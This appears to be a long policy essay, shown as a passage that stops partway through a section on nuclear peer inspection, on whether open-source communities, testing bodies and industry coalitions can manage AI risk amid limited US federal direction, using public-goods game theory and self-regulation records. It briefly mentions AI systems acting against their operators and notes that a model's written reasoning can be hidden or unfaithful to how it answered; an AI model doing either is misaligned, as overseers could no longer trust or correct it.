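# Open-source communities and research coalitions as a check on AI risk when governments give no direction

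## Who the bodies are and what "no government direction" means

Open-source communities and research coalitions influence how people build, test and release artificial intelligence, but they have no legal power over it. They include volunteer projects, non-profit foundations, independent testing organisations and groups of companies. The risks they work on range from misuse, such as using AI to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, to loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Regulators address the same risks through rules that bind every company in their scope and carry legal penalties, while a coalition binds only the organisations that join, for as long as they choose to stay.

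How much such groups can achieve is a pressing question in the United States. Several leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are headquartered there, and the federal government has left the safety of those models largely to voluntary action.

### The kinds of body

EleutherAI, an open-source project, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept on its own servers. The volunteers published a large training data set, several families of models and a software package for running standard tests on language models, and in 2023 turned the group into a non-profit research institute. A project like this has influence mainly because other people reuse its work. For example, a researcher who uses the testing package also adopts EleutherAI's choices about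 how to score a model.

Most people who want a publicly shared model get it from a hosting platform, the best known of which is run by Hugging Face. The platform's staff can ask uploaders for documentation, require a request form before a download, or take a model down. In 2022 they disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board full of hate speech. Anyone who already had a copy could still share it, so removing a model mostly just makes it harder to find.

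Foundations do less visible work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, manages the legal and financial affairs of software projects that competing companies depend on. It hosts the core of the Linux operating system and, since Meta handed it over in 2022, PyTorch, a toolkit many researchers use to build AI models. The foundation collects membership fees, holds trademarks and sets rules for how projects make decisions, which makes it harder for one company to take control of shared code.

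Two other bodies specialise in measurement. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that grew out of a speed contest for AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that measures how well chatbots avoid harmful answers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is a third-party evaluator, meaning that it tests models it did not build. Its best-known measure is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete unaided, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. METR can test a released model much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

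The AI Alliance combines technical work with advocacy. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, universities, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not founders. The members aimed to build safety tests and tools, support openly shared models, widen the choice of AI hardware, and explain the benefits of open development to the public and lawmakers. The advocacy is a reason to treat the other aims with some caution. IBM sells services around open models and Meta had built its AI strategy on them, so both had a commercial reason to argue that openness is safe, just as companies with closed models have one to argue the opposite. The Alliance also cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

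The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so Meta belongs to both groups. Only companies that develop frontier models can join. Members of a group this small can exchange details they would never publish, such as a new way of getting past a model's safeguards, but outsiders see little of what they exchange.

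### What tools they have

None of these bodies can fine anyone or order a product off the market. Their tools differ mostly in where the pressure comes from.

| Tool | Example | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Developers publish a "model card", a short document on a model's uses and limits | Standing among peers |
| Standard | Engineers agree on a written specification for how to do or measure something | Buyers and contracts that ask for it |
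| Test | METR or MLCommons measures what a model does | Trust in the tester |
| Licence | A developer lets people use a model but forbids listed uses | Copyright and contract law, if the owner sues |
| Shared information | Forum members warn each other of a new attack | The expectation of warnings in return |
| Publicity | A research group reports that a company broke a promise | Customers, staff, investors and reporters who care |
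| Exclusion | A platform removes a model, or a club expels a member | The value of what the excluded party loses |

Of these, only the licence can be enforced directly in court, and only if the owner finds out about the breach and thinks a lawsuit is worth the money. Exclusion can be severe where one body controls something everybody needs, but it is weak where the excluded party can go elsewhere, as it often can in open software.

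### Open source, open weights and closed models

People often call any AI model they can download "open source." The term has a narrower meaning, and the difference affects which of the tools above will work.

Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users send requests to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. An open-source model has to meet further requirements. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights,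 the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself, and some open-source advocates objected to that.

The weights of Meta's Llama models were free to download, but the Open Source Initiative did not accept the models as open source because their licence banned certain uses and required the very largest technology companies to ask Meta for permission. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which came with their code, data and snapshots from training, did qualify.

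The main safety trade-off is between control and scrutiny. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and repair a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this once the weights are public, because it cannot recall the copies. In exchange, researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and if the model is fully open-source, they can also trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it.

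### How far federal direction is absent

The United States began to build a federal testing regime in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of returning to office. His administration then spent a year removing rules, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* by the Yicai journalist 高 (2026). Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation, and an order that December targeted state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants to pressure states that kept them.

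Policy shifted in 2026 as the hacking abilities of new models became plain. On 2 June Trump signed an order giving agencies 60 days to design a classified testing process and a voluntary review framework. The testing would determine which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their skill at cyberattack and defence. Under the framework, the government and selected "trusted partners" could examine such a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The order expressly ruled out its use as authority for mandatory licensing or approval.

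On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August staff from more than ten companies went through the text at the White House, and according to 高, it was still unclear whether the wording was final. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

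There is a fair case for keeping test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Small developers and independent evaluators who have never seen the rules cannot prepare for them or judge whether they are any good.

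Open models are outside the framework in any case. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. All three spoke anonymously, but 高 reports the same from two people with knowledge of the August meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early restrictions on models through an open-weight coalition, arguing that open ones increase competition and help defenders. Under this framework, the federal government therefore does not ask for even a voluntary look at a model anyone can download before its release. Any checking before release falls to the developer, the hosting platform and the research community, except where a state or foreign law applies.

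"No government direction" here means that the United States has no public rule that applies to every company and that a company or an outside group could read in advance. The government still intervenes in individual cases. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used and to question the basis for the action against Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the result is a soft compliance system that is voluntary in name but leaves companies no room to refuse once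 the White House sees a national security risk.

### The federal testing centre

Technical direction would naturally come from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a centre in poor shape, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

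The same story says that officials asked CAISSI staff to report informally to an office of the White House. This rests on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim fits an earlier report by the news site The Information, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed in October. It said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. For outside groups, the loss of published results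 matters most at present, because they cannot check or build on unreleased tests.

In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, the Joint Commitment. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply.

### The split in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The broadest of the safety bills, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years. A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Solender (2026), in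 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. A third bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), none had enough support to reach the floor.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, argued for leaving the matter to companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that companies that want to slow down should do so. Johnson considers the industry's warnings about human extinction overstated and believes that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and "independent testing and real safeguards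 for the American people". She also opposes letting a weak federal standard displace state laws.

The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly. Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax", a word that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected. Tillis told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and what it would need to impose consequences on rule-breakers, and that Congress could then put some of that into law. Under this approach voluntary bodies would write the first draft of regulation, while Johnson sees them as a replacement for it.

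Democrats will soon control both chambers of Congress, having won majorities in the November midterm elections (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a strong system of third-party evaluation, a look at how best to promote open-source innovation, and a committee devoted to AI. In early December the party was still arguing that the speed of AI development demands action (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*). Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, Hickenlooper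 put the Democrats' likely strength at up to 56 seats, and Trump can veto whatever gets through.

Federal inaction also leaves other governments' rules in place. California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on companies, including American ones, that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

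## Theory: when voluntary cooperation on safety holds and when it breaks down

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and no one can be kept from using it. Street lighting is the usual example, and much AI safety work is similar. If one developer publishes a way to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, its rivals can copy the method for free. If one developer's careful testing prevents a disaster, every other developer keeps the public's trust as well.

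The developer therefore pays the whole cost of its precautions but receives only part of the benefit. This gives it a reason to free-ride on other developers' precautions instead of paying for its own.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each decide whether to test their new models carefully before release. Testing costs a developer $4 million. Each developer that tests saves $1.5 million for every developer, including itself, because accidents become rarer and customers trust the industry more. These numbers are invented, but economists have long used games of this form to study public goods.

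| Other developers who test | Payoff from testing | Payoff from not testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |

Whatever the others do, a developer is 2.5 better off if it doesn't test. So nobody tests and everyone gets 0, although each would get 3.5 if all five tested. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain the other four will test still does better by not testing. Cooperation therefore needs something that changes the payoffs.

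These payoffs also cover only the developers, so the table would be the same if each round of testing saved the public another 20. Even if all the developers acted together, they would reject a precaution that cost them more than it saved them, however much it benefited everyone else.

### Making membership worth something

One way to change the payoffs is to reserve a reward for careful developers. In 1965 the economist James Buchanan described such arrangements as clubs, whose members share a benefit and exclude outsiders, as members of a golf club do with their course. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to do more than the law requires. Everyone benefits from the cleaner air, but only members may display the programme's label, which customers, lenders and regulators can use to identify the careful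 companies.

Suppose a club gives the five developers a label worth 3 to each holder, perhaps because business customers prefer certified models. Testing costs a developer 4 and returns 1.5 to it, a net cost of 2.5, so a developer that tests and earns the label is 0.5 better off than if it stayed outside. A member could also take the label and skip the tests. If the club detects this with probability *p* and withdraws the label, the expected loss from cheating is 3*p*. Members have no incentive to cheat only if 3*p* is at least 2.5, so the club must catch at least five out of six cheats, or about 83%.

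Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against cheating: outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. All of them cost money. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but careful testing of an AI model happens inside a company, often on a model that no outsider has permission to use.

A more valuable label would lower the detection chance needed, to 0.5 at a value of 5. But a club cannot just choose what its label is worth. Strict standards make a label more impressive but discourage companies from joining. A long list of members makes it better known, but once every company has it, it no longer sets any of them apart. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash call the tension between attracting members and upholding standards inherent in all clubs. LEED, the American label for green buildings, eases this tension with tiers from Certified to Platinum.

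Companies and customers also have to trust the sponsor. Companies worry that it will tighten the rules after they have spent money on joining, and customers worry that it will quietly loosen them. Some programmes deal with this by giving outsiders a say or by making rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for instance, adopts or changes a standard only if three-quarters of its voting members and two-thirds of those who took part in drafting it approve.

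Finally, customers have to keep their side of the bargain, and they can free-ride too. A company may praise careful developers and then buy the cheapest or most capable model. This may be the hardest problem for AI, because the value of 3 in the example is only an assumption.

Clubs sometimes work. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They found that American facilities that joined spent less time violating environmental law and released less toxic pollution, on average, than they would have otherwise. The standard appealed most to companies with middling records, which are also the most common.

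However, those facilities already had to obey environmental law, and Prakash and Potoski treat clubs as an addition to public regulation. Regulators can also make a club's label more valuable. The Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to companies in 33/50, its voluntary programme on toxic chemicals, but research that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies. A club of American frontier developers has no comparable federal regulation to add to, and no inspectors who might visit its members less often.

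### When rivalry raises the cost

Now suppose fiercer competition raises the cost of testing from 4 to 5, because a developer that spends a month on tests may lose customers to a rival that launches first. The five would still gain by testing together, since each would get a benefit of 7.5 at a cost of 5. But testing now has a net cost of 3.5 to a single developer, and the label is worth only 3. Developers would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 3.5 divided by 3, or 1.17, which is impossible.

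Better auditing cannot make this club work. Even if audits caught every cheat, a developer could leave the club, and it would lose less by giving up the label than by testing.

If a developer caught skipping its tests must also pay a fine of 4, and the chance of being caught is 0.5, a cheat expects to lose half of 7 (the label, worth 3, plus the fine), or 3.5. This equals the net cost of testing, so compliance is possible again. Any increase in the fine or the chance of detection would make compliance more profitable than cheating.

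The fine must also apply to developers that leave the club. If only members owed it, a developer could resign, lose the label worth 3 and save 3.5 by skipping its tests. A fine set by law applies to non-members as well, so a developer that resigned and skipped its tests would lose the label and expect to pay 2 in fines. That total loss of 5 is more than the 3.5 it would save. At this detection rate, the fine would not be enough without the label, because the expected penalty of 2 is less than 3.5.

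### One provider, many contributors or the least careful actor

In the game so far, each developer's testing adds the same amount to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not add up this way. Under his "summation" rule, the amount of the public good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the "best-shot" rule it depends on the largest single contribution, and under the "weakest-link" rule on the smallest.

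A test suite is close to a best-shot good, because once someone has built a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, a second one of the same kind adds little. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary provision falls furthest short for goods like this, because everyone waits for someone else. Suppose a suite costs 4 to build and saves each of the five developers 1.5. No developer will build it alone, although it would save them 7.5 in total. This is fairly easy to fix, because one foundation could pay the 4, or the developers could pay 0.8 each. Nobody has to police developers that contribute nothing, since they do not make the suite any worse. Open-source projects and research consortia are well suited to this kind of work.

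Incident data follows the summation rule more closely. One company's record covers a small share of all failures, and every further record helps, so a partial coalition can be worth having. In the original game, if three developers test and two do not, each of the three ends up 0.5 better off than if nobody tested. The two outsiders get 4.5 each, which the three may come to resent.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied the same problem for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. When reliability depends on the sum of those efforts, whoever has the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Real cases are seldom that extreme, and the result depends on his simplified payoffs. Varian also found that when the participants are identical, adding more of them raises the ideal amount of effort but leaves the actual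 amount unchanged, which may matter more for a growing industry.

Restraint in releasing a dangerous capability is a weakest-link good. If four developers hold back a model that can break into computer systems and the fifth publishes the weights of a similar one, attackers get the capability anyway. Theory seems encouraging at first, because Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder under the weakest-link rule, where no one can rely on others to make up for a lapse. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that confirmed the predicted pattern.

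In the five-developer example, if testing again costs each developer 4 but the benefit of 7.5 arrives only if all five test, a developer whose rivals are all testing would lose 7.5 by skipping and save only 4. Each developer will therefore test without a label or a fine if it expects all the others to test, but it will skip if it expects even one of them to skip.

Voluntary cooperation holds only while the developers are alike. In Varian's model, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs. When costs differ, reliability falls as the number of participants grows, because each newcomer might have less to gain relative to its costs than anyone already in the group. Suppose testing costs the fifth developer 8. It would lose 0.5 by testing, so it doesn't test, and the other four each miss out on a gain of 3.5.

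The four could pay the fifth a little over 0.5 and still come out well ahead. A coalition can do much the same by giving a small developer free tools or staff time. But this works only if the coalition knows who the laggard is and the laggard accepts help. It also assumes, as Hirshleifer's model does, that the laggard is harmed along with everyone else when the chain breaks. A developer that publishes a dangerous model may gain users and fame while strangers bear the harm, and then free-riding may be worse than Hirshleifer predicted.

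Varian also considered legal rules that would restore the right level of effort. Where efforts add up, a court need only charge the party that could have prevented the failure most cheaply for the others' losses. This is strict liability, which applies however careful the party was, and it does not work in general for weakest-link systems. For those, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and anyone who fell below it pays for the failure. The stated level also gives the parties a common target, which helps because a weakest-link game has several stable outcomes, some much worse than others. Engineers in a voluntary body could write that standard of care, but a court would have to charge those who ignored it.

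### Governing a commons

There is real evidence that groups can restrain themselves without a regulator. The best known comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, some of them for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to meet eight conditions:

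- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its limits lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
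- Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, groups work in layers, with local bodies inside wider ones.

A small club such as the Frontier Model Forum meets some of these conditions. Its members are few and known to one another, and they write their own rules. Government acceptance is less certain because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Developers of open-weight models struggle to meet the first condition, since anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can join in.

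Monitoring is difficult for both open-source communities and research coalitions, because a developer cannot see a rival skip a safety test the way a farmer can see a neighbour taking water out of turn. Penalties that start small are also rare in clubs whose main sanction is expulsion.

Two further differences seem more serious. Herders who overgraze a meadow damage their own livelihood, so a rule that suits the group tends to protect the meadow. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the group that makes the rules, so developers could agree on rules that suit themselves without protecting outsiders. Ostrom's communities also had generations to correct their mistakes, while AI developers release new models every few months. Potoski and Prakash take from Ostrom the point that scholars should study the rules for making rules as well as the rules in force. The rules for making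 rules may matter more for AI, because any standard will need frequent revision.

### The case for cooperation between developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the fullest argument that AI developers can cooperate on safety. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were assessing the self-restraint of their own industry. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level while they all continue to compete in other respects.

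They start from the problem the five developers face. A company that cuts its safety work moves up in the race, its rivals cut theirs to keep pace, and all of the companies end up in roughly the same positions with riskier products. But they believe many companies would prefer to build safer systems. If so, the industry has a shared interest in escaping the race, and the task is to change what each company expects to gain or lose.

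They express this with two companies. Let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. Five changes help. Companies can come to trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint success (a higher *a*) or lose less when a rival lets them down (a higher *b*). Defectors can gain less from exploiting the others (a lower *c*), and joint failure can become more costly (a lower *d*).

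The same formula fits the original five-developer game if the other four act as a block. The payoffs are then 3.5, −2.5, 6 and 0, and no value of *p* makes testing worthwhile, so trusting the others to test makes no difference. Suppose, however, that a spotless industry record would gain each developer another 4 in public confidence, but only if all five tested. This raises *a* to 7.5, and testing becomes worthwhile for a developer who puts the chance that the others will test above 0.625.

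Askell and colleagues propose four ways to bring about such changes. Developers can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that their interests conflict more than they do. They can do joint research on shared safety problems. They can open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that no one risks much at a time. And they, along with customers, funders and governments, can reward high standards and penalise low ones.

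Repetition also helps, because a developer that cheats today has to deal with the same rivals tomorrow. Consider the case where the five developers play the original game repeatedly, with no bonus, and all stop testing for good once anyone skips. A developer that skips gets 6 instead of 3.5 in that round, and nothing afterwards. Testing is the better choice if the developer values each round at least 42% as much as the one before. If rivalry raises the cost of testing to 5, the threshold rises to 58%. Repetition can work without a label or a fine, but only if the others notice the cheating and the developers expect many more rounds. Askell and colleagues concede that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

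They acknowledge other limits. A company might neglect safety without meaning to, or its rivals might be unable to tell whether it had kept an agreement. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may be wrong. Latecomers do better in some markets, and companies there have less reason to rush.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) does not argue that cooperation makes regulation unnecessary. Its most plausible explanation for why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), states that such races generally arise where outside regulation is weak or absent. One of its examples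 of successful cooperation is the switch to lead-free solder in electronics. Manufacturers had little to fear from rivals that kept using lead, because EU law shut those rivals' products out of the market. The example therefore supports the case for regulation at least as well as the case for cooperation without it.

The better argument for relying on developers is that they know more than regulators and can act faster. This is a good reason to let them help write the rules, but it does not show that they will follow those rules.

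### The threat of law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect the government to impose something worse if they don't. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined voluntary environmental agreements by two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made the companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had headed off the legislation, however, the government had only weak control over how the companies carried them out. According to Héritier and Eckert, the two industries then performed differently because they faced different market incentives.

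The example of the five developers suggests why such a threat can work on a small industry. Suppose a strict law would cost each developer 10. In the original game, a developer saves a net 2.5 by skipping the tests. The threat cancels this saving if the developer believes that skipping them would raise the chance of the law by 25 percentage points. That is plausible with five well-known companies but not with 500 open-weight developers, because none of the 500 would expect its own behaviour to sway the legislature. Avoiding legislation is itself a public good for the industry, so companies can free-ride on it too.

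A credible threat of legislation may help self-regulation succeed without being enough to ensure it. Meyer describes a puzzling case in the intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process, but self-regulation still did not produce the result the theory predicts.

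A less generous reading of self-regulation under threat is that companies set up weak programmes to prevent stronger laws. Potoski and Prakash accept that this happens, but they think a programme's effects matter more than its founders' motives, since one that began as a way to fend off regulation can become more serious over time. Héritier and Eckert's findings suggest that this happens only if someone keeps up the pressure after companies have made their promises.

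In the United States, Speaker Johnson's preference for self-policing would remove that pressure, while Senator Tillis's approach would keep it, because Congress could still turn the industry's rules into law. Even after the midterm elections, a filibuster or veto could block such a law, which makes the threat much less credible than the Commission's was.

### What companies can run by themselves

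*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) offers a more practical test of self-regulation. It covers 20 ways to govern AI at inference time, when a trained model is running and answering requests, including checks on customers' identities, filters on a model's answers and technical proof of which model is running. Ansari rated each one under four arrangements as a main lever, a supporting measure, irrelevant or blocked by the arrangement itself.

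| Who governs | Main lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation ranks weakest. Most of its 12 supporting mechanisms are things the big companies already do, such as limiting how fast a customer can send requests. A voluntary agreement could make these practices a common minimum, but only for the companies that sign.

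The only lever is access to a model's written reasoning, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Companies currently show this reasoning in different forms, and Ansari thinks a consortium could agree on a common approach more easily than a legislature could impose one. Access to the reasoning is a rather weak safeguard, which the study rates adequate only against users of low or medium skill. A company can hide the reasoning, and what the model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

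The three blocked mechanisms would give outsiders proof of what a company is running. One uses secure hardware to confirm which model is answering. Another uses a mathematical proof that the model produced a given answer, without revealing the model. The third attaches a hardware-backed certificate to each output. All three need someone independent to check the proof or vouch for the certificate, and companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance cannot fill that role. In the case of the five developers, these mechanisms would raise the chance of detection, which a club with a valuable label needs.

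The blocked ratings follow partly from Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which covers only arrangements without an independent certifier. Ansari accepts that a consortium with accredited laboratories or outside auditors could earn higher ratings. The result is therefore evidence against a club made up only of companies, but much weaker evidence against a coalition that gives an evaluator such as METR real access. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked some of the study's separate ratings of technical readiness, but not the ratings of the four arrangements.

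Cloud platforms, which are also private companies, have the most ways to control how models are used. They can set conditions for every request that passes through their computers and cut off a customer who breaks them, whether or not that customer joined a club. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine sends no requests through a platform, and Ansari finds that neither the platforms nor a club of developers can reach them.

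## The record of self-regulation in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers, biologists and software companies all tried to manage a shared risk themselves before AI developers did. Some had inspectors and a government agency to back them up, while others had little beyond a written promise. Their records can show how the incentives in the five-developer example play out among real companies.

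### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged every chemical company's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

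The codes gave companies a lot of discretion. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose its own target and could start with office paper. It graded its own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

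King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants. To make plants comparable, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions.

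Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on only the relatively few companies that joined or left during the period. Either way, they found no sign that the programme helped. Without the comparison with non-members, the association could have credited its code with a large improvement among members, because emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in the same years.

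In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted some of the data behind this result because a factory whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also worried that the companies that joined were already different from those that didn't, so they used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into the programme without directly changing its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members again did no better than non-members. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress.

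After what Quality Digest describes as an intense debate among members, the association eventually made certification by an independent auditor mandatory from 2005. This seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

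Andrew King was more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, where he credited the industry with creating a system to discipline members. He also cited newer research in which participants were more likely to have environmental management systems that cut the toxic chemicals they generated. But the two certification studies found no improvement in emissions or accidents, which are what people who live near a plant care about most.

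The law may partly explain this. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what American regulation required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. If non-members had to do most of the same things anyway, certification did less to distinguish members from them.

An AI code that required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but let each choose its own tests and pass marks, would repeat Responsible Care's main weakness. Its failure would also be harder to detect, because AI developers file no federal reports comparable to those in the Toxics Release Inventory.

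### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at one another's plants. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). All 22 companies licensed to build or run commercial nuclear plants are members, and their dues cover most of INPO's budget of about $110 million.

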